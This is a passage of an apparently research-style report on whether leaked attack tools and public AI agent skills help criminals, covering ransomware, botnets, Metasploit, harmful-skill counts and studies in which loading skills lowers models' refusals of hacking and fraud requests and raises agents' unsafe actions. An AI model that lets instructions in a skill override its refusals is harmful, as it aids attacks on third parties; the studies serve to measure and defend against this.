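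Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose the quality *q* of the goods is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer will pay up to 1.5*q*. If both could see the quality, everything would sell, but the buyer can't. At any price *p*, only sellers with goods worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer will pay at most 1.5 times that, or 0.75*p*. Since this is always less than *p*, nobody trades.

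Some trade continues in real markets, and Herley and Florêncio treat cheating as a tax on each purchase. In their illustration, the average fraud on a stolen card is $350, but banks block 90% of it, so a good card is worth $35 to a criminal. Cards sell for $3.50. If buyers insist on doubling their money, each card must return $7 on average, so only one card in five is genuine and the tax is 80%.

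The 80% tax depends heavily on the guess about how much fraud banks block. If they block 97%, a good card is worth $10.50 and the tax is 33%. If they block 98%, the tax falls to zero, and cards are cheap because they are nearly worthless. Cheating could explain the low prices, but this calculation does not show how common it was.

Their argument about who pays the tax does not depend on that figure. Criminals who find a reliable partner stay with that partner, and organised gangs do most things in-house. The people left trading with strangers are newcomers, people with goods they can't turn into money themselves, and rippers. On this view, a busy market full of cheap criminal goods does not show that crime has become easy.

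Later evidence supports parts of this. Members of the Zeus forums discussed hidden backdoors in free copies of the toolkit, which could let someone else take over the computers that the user had infected. One shared list of targets included WebMoney, a payment service that the criminals themselves used. And the importance of cash-out in the figures from *Plug and Prey?* fits the claim that people sell what they can't exploit. But those markets could reduce cheating by holding payments in escrow and publishing buyers' reviews, which the chat channels didn't do. Van Wegberg and colleagues recorded more than 564,000 transactions, whereas the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had not confirmed a single sale.

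Ransomware-as-a-service further reduced what the buyer had to do by replacing one-off purchases with a continuing relationship, in which the ransomware group could watch its affiliates' negotiations. The National Crime Agency's figures show how LockBit's affiliates fared up to February 2024.

| Stage reached | Affiliates | Share of all affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 100% |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% |
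| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| Appear to have received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

Up to 114 affiliates paid to join and never made any money. Herley and Florêncio would have expected many buyers to lose money, but these affiliates were not obviously cheated by rippers. The software LockBit gave them worked well enough to make LockBit the most prolific group in the world. It seems more likely that they failed at the parts LockBit left to them, or that their victims refused to pay. Nobody has published how experienced these affiliates were, and some may have been capable people who lost interest or worked for a rival group.

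An affiliate who earned nothing may still have done serious damage, since encrypting a hospital's records harms it whether or not it pays. The National Crime Agency describes the damage these affiliates caused as unknown. It also reports that after the police operation, when only 69 affiliates were still active, the attacks seemed to come from less sophisticated people and had less impact. LockBit's ruined reputation and damaged servers must explain some of the decline, but it also suggests that results depended a good deal on who was using the software.

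### Ransomware groups in 2026

There are now more ransomware groups than ever, and they claim more victims. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks from July to September 2026, a quarterly record (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives a total of almost 3,000 for the same quarter, with the groups The Gentlemen and Qilin in the lead. Yet the field has never been so fragmented. The ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity that the security company Check Point observed (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). In July, another security company, Black Kite, found that more than one new group was appearing every week (Palmer, 2026, *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report*).

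These counts of brands and claimed victims may reflect an influx of newcomers. More groups competing for affiliates could well mean lower fees and less vetting. But the counts don't show much about how many people are involved or how skilled they are. Groups also exaggerate their victim numbers, as LockBit did after the police operation when it padded its new leak site with old victims and attacks by other groups. And a new brand may be a new name for experienced people, since affiliates move when a group collapses, as Khoroshev knew when he went looking for them.

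Some of the current attacks need less technical skill than anything in the Conti manual. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) opens with a letter warning senior partners at law firms that several groups are targeting them personally. Coveware sells help to ransomware victims, so it has an interest in alarming them, but it also sees many cases first-hand. The attackers take a partner's direct phone number and email address from the firm's website, then write and call until the partner makes a mistake. They do not hack through the firm's defences, and software hardly matters. Most of the work is researching the partner, which an AI agent could do, and deceiving them over the phone.

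## What happened when attack tools were free to copy?

Affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group had to pay to join. In September 2022 someone posted on Twitter the program that generates its ransomware, and anybody with a copy has since been able to make the ransomware for free. Most public agent skills are also free to copy, so their closest precedents are tools that somebody leaked, like LockBit's, or that security professionals published on purpose.

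### Zeus and Mirai

The source code of Zeus, a toolkit for stealing banking logins, leaked in May 2011, so anyone who had a copy could change the program as well as run it. Within about a year, criminals were selling new toolkits built from it, including Ice IX and Citadel. Customers paid for something close to what they could have had for free, probably because the sellers kept it working and helped with problems. A free copy was no easier for a beginner to configure than a bought one. Programmers who could turn the code into a product seem to have gained most directly from the leak.

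Mirai's users had much less to do. It infected cheap internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers, then used them to flood targets with traffic. It found the devices automatically by scanning the internet and trying 62 common logins that owners had never changed. Its author posted the code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. According to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), he hoped copycats would help hide his own botnet, and within three weeks they had more than doubled the number of infected devices.

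In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues collected 1,028 samples of the malware and mapped the servers that controlled the infected devices. By the end of February 2017, five months after the release of Mirai's source code, they had found 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common, and 48 different password lists. They also recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, many of them game servers.

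Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that the group with the most infected devices was the one that attacked Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on to direct visitors to them. The attack on 21 October, three weeks after the release, disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter, although the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services. The researchers found no sign that this group had developed the malware further, while another group that kept adding new passwords ranked only 19th of the 33. An almost unmodified copy was therefore enough to do serious damage. The operator still had to run the control servers, so he was probably not a complete beginner, but the software broke into the devices for him.

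The number of people behind these botnets is uncertain. Antonakakis and colleagues could not tie each group of servers to a separate operator, and SecurityWeek reported that the security company Fortinet had traced four named Mirai variants to a single author. The operators were also competing for the same devices. Mirai removed rival malware from each device it infected, and Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 control servers. Thirty-three botnets therefore did much less than 33 times the damage of one. Nine days before the code was released, the original botnet carried out one of the largest attacks on record, against the website Krebs on Security.

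The code stayed in use for years. Joven (2018), in *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath*, counted 13,281 pieces of malware for such devices in 2016 and 80,853 in 2018. Mirai's share rose from about 3% to about 31%, or from roughly 400 pieces to 25,000. Other malware for the same devices more than quadrupled, so some of Mirai's growth would probably have happened anyway. Joven also lists four earlier leaks of code for attacking such devices, going back to 2008, and none of those botnets became nearly as notorious.

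### Leaked ransomware

Babuk was a ransomware group that shut down in 2021. The program it used to generate ransomware leaked that June, according to The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators*, and the full source code followed in September. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* (2023) identified ten ransomware families that used the code to attack ESXi, which companies use to run many virtual servers on one machine. The families appeared between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. Until early 2022, there had been few signs that anyone was adapting the code.

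SentinelOne suggests that the leak helped attackers who lacked the expertise to write ransomware for Linux systems. They may already have been able to break into companies, so the code could have saved existing criminals some programming without bringing in many new ones. People also copied the Babuk name. Allender and Sirokova (2025) investigated a supposed comeback called "Babuk Locker 2.0". Other forum users were calling its promoters scammers.

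Copies appeared much sooner after LockBit's leak, which *A disgruntled developer is the alleged source of the leak* (Paganini, 2022) attributes to an unhappy insider. The leaked program was a builder, which generates ransomware from settings the user chooses, with no programming. *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs*, by the security company Kaspersky, describes an attack immediately after the leak by a previously unknown group calling itself the National Hazard Agency. Kaspersky later examined 396 samples of this version of LockBit, of which 312 came from the leaked builders, according to Security Affairs. In 77 of the 396, the ransom note did not mention LockBit, so someone outside the group had probably made them. Outsiders may have made more than these 77, because a newcomer had good reason to keep a name that frightened victims.

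Many samples used the builder's default settings, which Kaspersky attributed to urgency or "lazy actors". Using the defaults is weak evidence of low skill, because they worked. The intruders in the National Hazard Agency attack used methods similar to those of the main ransomware groups, so at least some users of the free builder already knew how to move through a company's network.

Ransom demands are better evidence of newcomers. Cisco Talos found that several new groups using leaked code and builders, including the builder for a simpler ransomware called Chaos, demanded between $3.50 and $4,390. Well-known groups typically asked for millions. Talos suggests that the people making the small demands may be working alone, testing their ransomware cautiously, or new to the business. They had working ransomware but apparently no access to victims who could pay much. This fits the experience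 of LockBit's own affiliates, many of whom had the software and never earned anything.

Copies of LockBit's ransomware appeared almost at once because the builder left users little to do, while the main wave of ransomware built on Babuk's source code took a year or more because somebody had to adapt it. An AI agent that can write code would presumably shorten the delay caused by adapting code, with or without a skill.

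### Publishing attack tools on purpose

Security professionals publish attack tools too, and the best known is Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits that dates from 2003. Each exploit is a module, and all modules share an interface, so someone who has learned to use one can use the others. Licensed testers run Metasploit to check whether a client's systems are vulnerable, and criminals can download the same software. Criminals have also obtained Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testers. Like a skill registry, Metasploit packages many people's expertise in a standard form, though its modules are programs that do the same thing each time.

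Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, tried to find out who was using Metasploit. They ran its attacks against a decoy system in a laboratory to learn what traces each left, then searched for similar traces in four years of records from about 50 such decoys in 30 countries. Attacks peaked within a day or two of a module's release and then almost stopped, and some came shortly before the release. They had expected to see beginners, with attacks building up over days as word spread and then slowly tailing off. They concluded that the users were organised people who watched for new exploits and already controlled networks of infected computers.

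The study's method may make the pattern look sharper than it was. To exclude unrelated traffic, the study mostly kept groups of traces whose busiest day fell within five days of a release, which would have removed a wave of beginners that peaked two weeks later. The decoys also recorded only attackers who scanned large parts of the internet, so they would have missed a beginner trying Metasploit on one school's server. The study shows that capable attackers used new modules quickly, but it does not rule out that beginners did too.

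A later case supports the same conclusion. In May 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, a flaw that let an intruder take over older Windows computers without a password. Metasploit released a module for it on 6 September. Microsoft (2019) reported that crashes of the affected Windows service rose from 10 to 100 a day starting on that date, and that the unstable module was the likely cause. In late October, researchers' decoy computers began crashing, and Microsoft confirmed that someone was using the module to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers. That software contacted the same server as an earlier mining campaign that had not used BlueKeep, so the attackers were probably an existing group using a new method. Legitimate testers may also have caused some of the crashes.

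### Does public code lead to attacks?

Most flaws never get public exploit code, but when they do, it usually appears quickly. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 flaws and found that about 4.1% had public code within a year. The median time to publication was two days, although the average was 91 days because some code came out much later.

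The best-known measurements of what happens next come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a given flaw, so that companies can decide what to fix first. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examined 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, using records of attacks from four security organisations. The categories below overlap.

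| Flaws | Number | Share exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With published exploit code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With an exploit in Metasploit or a similar tool | 283 | 37.1% |
| In Microsoft products | 1,333 | 21.2% |
| In Adobe products | 747 | 15.9% |
| In Apple products | 877 | 0.8% |

Flaws with exploits in Metasploit or a similar tool were ten times as likely to be attacked as the average flaw. But being in a Microsoft product raised the rate more than having published exploit code did, presumably because so many people use Microsoft products. Researchers like to write exploits for widely used software and criminals like to attack it, so published exploits and attacks could go together even if publishing the code had no effect on the criminals.

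An invented example shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flaws are attractive to attackers, who exploit 40% of those and 1% of the rest whether or not anyone publishes code. Researchers publish code for half of the attractive flaws and 5% of the rest. That makes 95 flaws with code, of which attackers exploit about 20, or 22%. Among the other 905, they exploit about 29, or 3%. They therefore exploit flaws with code about seven times as often as flaws without it, even though the code has no effect on their choices.

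Jacobs and colleagues' statistical model deals with part of this problem by comparing flaws with similar vendors and technical features. Published code still multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 4.5, and an exploit in Metasploit or a similar tool multiplied them by a further 7.4. In their worked example, BlueKeep, the scores for each feature add up to 2.984, which converts to a 95% probability of exploitation. Without the two scores for exploit code, the total would be −0.516 and the probability 37%. That difference of 58 percentage points may not all be due to the code, because the model doesn't measure how many vulnerable computers are reachable from the internet or how easy a flaw is to exploit, and both would attract researchers and criminals alike.

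*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 192,035 flaws and a more complex model. In December 2022, attackers targeted 60.5% of the flaws that had a Metasploit module, but these made up only 14.9% of all the flaws they targeted that month, so attackers have other sources. Most new public exploit code no longer goes through Metasploit. In 2022, people published exploits on GitHub for 1,591 flaws, while Metasploit added 94. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the scoring system still used public exploit code as an input in 2025. This is good evidence that the code helps to predict attacks, but it doesn't show why.

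These attack records are also biased toward public exploits. The sensors mostly recognise attacks from known patterns, and patterns are easier to write for exploits that everyone can read. Attacks with private exploits are more likely to go unseen, which would make public code look more important than it is. The records also include failed attempts and some harmless scanning by researchers.

The timing of attacks on a single flaw is better evidence of cause, because the flaw stays the same while the code becomes available. BlueKeep crashes jumped on the day of the Metasploit release, which is hard to explain unless the release caused the jump. Exploit kit developers also took crucial code from published research. Publication therefore probably causes some attacks, but the size of the effect is unknown and likely to be smaller than the raw tenfold difference.

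### The argument over publishing

Rapid7 (2019), the security company behind Metasploit, defended the BlueKeep module by arguing that "democratic access to attacker capabilities, including exploits, is critical for defenders". On this view, well-funded criminals and governments will have exploits anyway, but a small company's security team can test its own systems only if someone publishes the exploits. Supporters add that publishing exploits pushes software makers to release fixes sooner, and users to install them.

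Kenna Security, which sells software for managing security flaws, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), Kenna's report on the study, says that publishing exploit code before a fix was available did not create a sense of urgency among companies about installing fixes. It also gave attackers an average advantage of 47 days, though part of that may have a different cause, since exploits that come out before a fix are often ones attackers are already using.

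Defenders did better when the fix came first. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* compares how quickly several hundred organisations installed fixes with how quickly attacks spread among them, and finds that defenders were ahead most of the time. This is somewhat surprising, because an earlier Kenna and Cyentia study, cited by Jacobs and colleagues, put the median time to fix a flaw at 100 days, while Householder and colleagues put the time for exploit code to appear at two days. Defenders evidently kept their lead because attacks also spread slowly. But an average lead does not help the slowest companies. Computer Weekly reported that hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked the BlueKeep fix months after its release.

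The evidence on software makers is harder to interpret. Bellis says in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap* that vendors fix the vast majority of flaws before the public listing, so exploit code rarely comes out early enough to put direct pressure on them. But vendors may be quick because they expect researchers to publish, and counts of flaws and fixes can't show whether that is the reason.

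Defenders also learn from free attack tools. Microsoft could detect the BlueKeep module by early September, so customers of its security service had protection before the October attacks. Researchers used the leaked source code of the Babuk ransomware to release a free decryption tool about two months after the leak, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*.

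These benefits apply to some agent skills more than others. A skill for testing networks can help a small security team much as Metasploit does, and some security firms publish skills for that purpose. A skill for defrauding pensioners has no legitimate use in testing, and it exploits people rather than software flaws that a vendor could patch. At most, reading it gives defenders a better idea of what to warn people about.

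## What harmful skills are publicly available, and who downloads them?

Unlike Metasploit, a single collection that one company maintains, skill registries take contributions from thousands of authors, so counting the skills meant for attacks requires going through them. Jiang and colleagues did this in March 2026 for two registries, ClawHub and Skills.Rest, and flagged 4,858 of 98,440 skills (4.93%) as harmful. The share that deals with hacking is closer to 1%, and nobody knows how much of that serves criminals.

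### Counting harmful skills

The team collected 26,629 skills from ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, and 71,811 from Skills.Rest, which lists skills hosted mostly on GitHub. They gave a language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, a table of 21 kinds of forbidden or risky use, along with each skill's name, description and section headings. The model scored each skill from 0 to 1 in every category it seemed to violate. The team averaged the scores from three runs and counted a skill as harmful if its highest category average was above 0.60.

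Two people labelled 500 skills by hand to choose that cut-off, agreeing on 93% of them before discussing the rest. At a cut-off of 0.60, 74% of the skills the model flagged were harmful (precision), and it flagged 92% of the skills the two people had labelled harmful (recall).

The recall figure may be too high because all 500 skills tested already had scores of at least 0.50. A skill with a bland description and harmful instructions further down could easily score lower, and the test would have missed it. The number of such skills is unknown.

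The 74% precision figure is also uncertain because the team sampled 50 skills from each band of scores, regardless of how many skills the band contained. Their results imply that slightly under half of the skills scoring between 0.60 and 0.65 were harmful, compared with 96% of those above 0.95. True precision is therefore lower than 74% if most flagged skills scored just above the cut-off, and higher if most scored near the top. At 74%, about 3,600 of the 4,858 flagged skills would be harmful, or 3.7% of all the skills.

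### What the 4,858 skills are for

The percentages in this table are shares of all skills on each registry. The last four rows are categories within prohibited uses, and they overlap because a skill can violate several policies.

| | ClawHub | Skills.Rest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged skills | 2,355 (8.8%) | 2,503 (3.5%) | 4,858 (4.9%) |
| Professional advice without safeguards | 748 (2.8%) | 935 (1.3%) | 1,683 (1.7%) |
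| Prohibited uses | 1,607 (6.0%) | 1,568 (2.2%) | 3,175 (3.2%) |
| Cyber attacks | 283 (1.1%) | 851 (1.2%) | 1,134 (1.2%) |
| Privacy violations | 615 (2.3%) | 347 (0.5%) | 962 (1.0%) |
| Fraud and scams | 619 (2.3%) | 307 (0.4%) | 926 (0.9%) |
| Platform abuse | 507 (1.9%) | 225 (0.3%) | 732 (0.7%) |

More than a third of the flagged skills offer professional advice without the safeguards that AI companies require. One estimates the risk of death for patients in intensive care. It is professionally written and draws on published medical research, but it doesn't tell the user to have a clinician check the result. Leaving that out may be a bad idea, but it has nothing to do with whether skills make crime easier.

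The prohibited uses also vary. Jiang and colleagues' published examples include a skill that makes the agent bad-tempered and foul-mouthed and another that monitors employees at work. The platform abuse category includes creating accounts in bulk, breaking the rules of sites such as LinkedIn, and removing AI safeguards, so the study gives no separate figure for safeguard removal. Hacking and fraud together account for 1,958 skills, or about 2% of the two registries, counting the 102 that fall into both categories only once.

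ClawHub's overall rate of harmful skills is two and a half times that of Skills.Rest, but the two have nearly the same share of cyber-attack skills. The gap comes mostly from fraud, privacy violations, platform abuse and unsupervised advice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the registries' design explains the gap better than their moderation does. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

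### How many are tools for testers?

The policies behind the cyber-attack category forbid breaking into systems "without authorization of the system owner", but a skill's file usually doesn't show whether its user has that authorization. One skill that scored 0.99 automates testing websites for a common flaw and then exploiting it, which is useful to both licensed testers and criminals. Another skill gives worked examples for several well-known password-cracking programs. Those programs were already easy to get, so the skill adds only instructions for using them.

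Other studies have had the same difficulty. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that attack their own users. Of 762 skills that behaved suspiciously when run, they cleared 605. Most of the 605 were harmless security tools, such as software for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) or for managing passwords.

A large amount of such material is available. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) started with 12,402 distinct skills from three marketplaces and narrowed them to 400 whose procedures for finding flaws in source code could be applied to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

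The 1,134 cyber-attack skills are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many the scorer found that were written for criminals. A skill author's intentions matter less, though, to whether novices can get attack instructions, as is also true of Metasploit.

### Later counts

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the ClawHub registry nearly doubled from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, then grew slightly to 68,096 in July. The paper's March figure is a quarter higher than Jiang and colleagues' count from two days earlier, so a registry's reported size depends on the counting method. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directory skills.sh had over 1.3 million skills on 18 October. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports over four million on SkillsMP, which collects skill files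 from elsewhere.

The best later estimate of what is in them comes from *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and SkillsMP between 28 July and 25 August and judged 338 of them (5.4%) to be malicious or suspicious. This does not confirm the 4.93%, because the two studies counted different things. Pandey and colleagues looked for hostile intent, including skills that secretly attack the installer, but not for careless medical or financial advice.

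Pandey and colleagues found 345 listings with any sign of a threat. The largest group, about a third of them, consisted of offensive tools that authors had published openly. That is roughly 115 listings, or 1.8% of the sample. They call these tools dual-use "by construction" and leave it to the marketplaces to decide whether to host them.

The sample left out the most popular skills and those that almost nobody used, and one publisher accounted for 266 of the listings. Three of the five researchers work at Metano Labs, which owns the scanner. When they rescanned 89 listings, 84% got the same verdict, and they had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand. Still, estimates from two quite different methods were that between 1% and 2% of listings are openly offensive skills.

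If that share also held for skills.sh, it would have 13,000 to 26,000 harmful skills. Nobody has checked, and many would be copies. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from one collection of 703 malicious skills, 193 were left.

### Who publishes them

The harmful skills on ClawHub came from 1,626 accounts, which posted an average of 1.4 each, so more than half posted only one. The most productive tenth posted a third of the total. Posting was more concentrated on Skills.Rest, where the top tenth of 1,006 accounts posted nearly half of the 2,503 harmful skills and one account posted 82. One person can hold several accounts, so the number of authors is probably somewhat smaller than the number of accounts.

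These accounts were 15% of all authors on ClawHub and 11% of those on Skills.Rest. With shares that large, many were probably ordinary people whose trading assistant or tool for collecting social network data happened to break a policy, rather than people trying to equip criminals. The exploit kits and booters of earlier years came from a few dozen suppliers, each of whom had to keep a service running. Someone who posts a skill doesn't have to maintain it, which may be why there are so many suppliers.

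### What the download figures show

Skills.Rest does not publish download figures, so the study's download data come only from ClawHub. The median harmful skill there had 261 downloads, against 229 for other skills. Of the harmful skills, 2.2% had no downloads, compared with 12.6% of the rest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that users are more attracted to tools that violate policies.

On average, however, harmful skills had fewer downloads than the others (648 versus 832), because a few harmless skills are extremely popular. Harmful skills made up 8.8% of ClawHub's listings and, by these averages, received about 7% of its downloads. Pandey and colleagues also found no sign that popular skills were more likely to be malicious or openly offensive. On ClawHub, 4.6% of listings in the least-downloaded group of their sample showed signs of a threat, compared with 2.0% in the most-downloaded group.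 They found no trend on SkillsMP, where they measured popularity by stars (users' public endorsements). Popular skills on both sites were somewhat more likely to expose the installer to risk, for instance by handling sensitive data, but this does not by itself indicate malicious intent.

The comparison of medians also doesn't adjust for the skills' age. A skill uploaded the day before the count had little time to collect downloads, so the medians may differ because the harmful skills were older on average. Age can matter a lot on ClawHub, where Xiong and Zhang found that skills with more downloads in June were more likely to still be listed in July. But the relationship reversed once they adjusted for how long each skill had been up.

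Even a fair comparison would show little about hacking, because the median of 261 downloads covers all 2,355 flagged skills on ClawHub. Of these, 748 give professional advice and at most 283 are for cyber attacks. Three-quarters of the cyber-attack skills are on Skills.Rest. As an example of users adopting harmful skills, the study cites one for generating sexual content, which had 215 downloads, fewer than the typical harmless skill.

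Much of ClawHub's download count is probably automatic. By June, the median listing had 515 downloads, and the less popular half of listings averaged about 360 each, yet 78% of listings had no stars and no comments. On skills.sh, nearly half of all skills have been installed exactly once. It seems unlikely that hundreds of people chose almost every obscure skill on ClawHub. Search engines, mirror sites and agents that fetch the same skill repeatedly could all add to the count, as could researchers, since several teams copied all or most of ClawHub during 2026. If such copying adds a few hundred downloads to every listing, the difference between 261 and 229 is very weak evidence of what people want.

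Even if all the downloads were by people who wanted the skill, the figures would not show whether those people were novices, licensed testers or experienced criminals, or whether any of them attacked anyone. Unlike the leaked booter database, which recorded each attack and its victim, a download counter records only downloads. Jiang and colleagues found that harmful skills get downloads but few stars, and suggest that people avoid being publicly associated with them. But the median number of stars was zero for harmless skills too, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

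### When the installer is the victim

Someone who installs a skill to attack others may be attacked by its author instead. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the registries Skills.Rest and SkillsMP and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys as bait, then read the ones that misbehaved. They confirmed that 157 skills, or 0.16% of the total, were malicious, and traced 54% of these to a single operator. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

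The count of 157 may be too low, because the test ran each skill for only 60 seconds and some attacks wait longer than that to start. It may also be too high, because Yang and colleagues examined the same 157 skills and agreed that only 95 were designed to harm the user. They classed 34 as benign and the rest as risky or unclear.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on the ClawHub registry on 20 April, or nearly 1%. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 could still be found there. Two accounts had posted 88% of the malicious skills, whereas harmful skills come from a great many people who each post one or two.

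Some reported rates are much higher, mainly because they use smaller denominators. An early audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, a figure that *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) repeats along with a later total of 824. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March statement by Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800, roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Jiang and colleagues counted 26,629 that month. Counts also go out of date quickly. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills and warned that attackers often upload many at once and republish the same skill under new names.

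These studies don't report how many malicious skills posed as hacking tools. The ones that Liu and colleagues describe mostly had dull names. One was a calculator that gave its author control of the user's computer. But posing as a hacking tool would help a malicious skill's author, because users expect such a tool to run strange commands and contact unfamiliar servers, and they are unlikely to complain to the police. Buyers of the Zeus toolkit worried, with good reason, about hidden backdoors. An experienced criminal might read a skill's files before running them, but a novice who relies on the agent to understand the skill probably won't.

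## Does a skill change what an AI model will do, and how well it does it?

Download counts don't show whether a harmful skill helps the person who installs it. A skill could help by getting the model to agree to something it would otherwise refuse, or by making it better at the task. These effects need separate measurements, because a model can be willing to do a task without being able to do it well, and vice versa. On the evidence so far, skills can have both effects, but the size of each varies greatly between models. There seems to be no trial comparing novices who have a hacking skill with novices who have only the agent.

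### The same harmful request, with and without a skill

Jiang and colleagues, who counted the harmful skills on two registries, also tested six models on 200 such skills. Of these, 130 were for prohibited uses such as hacking and fraud, and 70 gave professional advice without the required safeguards. For each skill, the team prepared a harmful request that the skill would help with. They gave each request to every model twice, once after the model had read the skill and once without it, for a total of 1,200 answers in each condition.

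The models refused 59.6% of the requests without the skill and 42.4% with it. Prohibited uses accounted for 205 of the 206 fewer refusals, and the refusal rate for those uses fell from 91.3% to 65.0%. The models almost never refused to give professional advice, with or without the skill.

A model can also agree and then say nothing useful, so the team calculated a harm score as well. Another model acted as judge. It decided whether each answer was a refusal and rated its harmfulness, *h*, from 1 to 5. For prohibited uses the formula is

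harm score = (1 − *R*) × (*h* − 1) / 4

where *R* is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. A refusal therefore scores 0, and an answer rated 4 scores 0.75. For professional advice, the team multiplied this by (2 − *H* − *D*) / 2, where *H* is 1 if the answer recommends human review and *D* is 1 if it discloses the use of AI. An answer rated 4 then scores 0.375 with one of these safeguards and 0 with both. The average harm score rose from 0.27 without the skills to 0.47 with them.

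The table covers only the requests for prohibited uses.

| Model | Refusals without the skill | Refusals with the skill | Harm score without | Harm score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 99% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 81% | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 72% | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 67% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 26% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
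| Average | 91% | 65% | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Skills made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 Mini but a very large difference to GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. Loading a skill therefore doesn't always have this effect, and developers can probably train most of it away. The GPT-5.4 Mini result needs some caution because the team also used that model to draft the requests and judge the answers. Two researchers checked 99 of its judgements by hand and found that it had identified refusals correctly 92% of the time.

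Hacking was the worst category, with an average harm score that rose from 0.08 to 0.65. The score for fraud rose from 0.13 to 0.51. Each average is based on only ten skills, or 60 answers. The models refused even less often in a third condition, in which the user did not state a harmful aim. Jiang and colleagues think that models' training to refuse harmful requests from users carries over poorly to text they receive through a skill.

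The team judged only what the models wrote, without having them carry anything out, and left out the skills' scripts. A skill already contains harmful instructions, so a model that repeats them gets a high harm score without giving the user anything new. Refusals are the better measure here because they don't have this problem.

The team wrote 62 of the 200 skills themselves because some categories, such as election interference, were rare or absent on the registries. All the hacking and fraud skills were real ones. Reasoning was off for five of the models and at its lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash. More reasoning might help a model notice more, but it might also lead the model to justify helping. None of the six models is among the strongest now, and GPT-4o, which has the largest effect in the table, dates from 2024.

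### Harmless skills and harmful requests

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used harmless skills to test whether any long text would lower refusals and whether the skill has to be harmful, neither of which Jiang and colleagues tested. They gave five small models instructions for ordinary jobs such as uploading files, publishing content or completing a purchase. The default skills came from the agents' own successful attempts at harmless tasks, with no harmful material used in writing them.

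The team then ran the models as agents in three test environments. One involves online services and includes requests for fraud and cybercrime, another involves general computer use, and the third is a simulated household. Together they contain 316 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. For each request, the system gave the agent the three most relevant skills, and the team compared the result with what the same agent did without skills. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they counted the agents' actions rather than their writing.

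Skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. They raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action by the same amount, from 43.1% to 53.4%. This share rose for all five models in all three environments. Skills written by human experts had similar effects, adding 8.7 points to success on harmless tasks and 12.7 points to the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe actions.

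Two controls suggest that the relevant content of the skills was responsible. When the team replaced the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, the agents took unsafe actions on 39.1% of the harmful requests. When it gave them skills picked at random from the same collection, they did so on 43.4%, almost the same as with no skills. Removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills also reduced unsafe actions in all three environments, although the team tried this with only one model.

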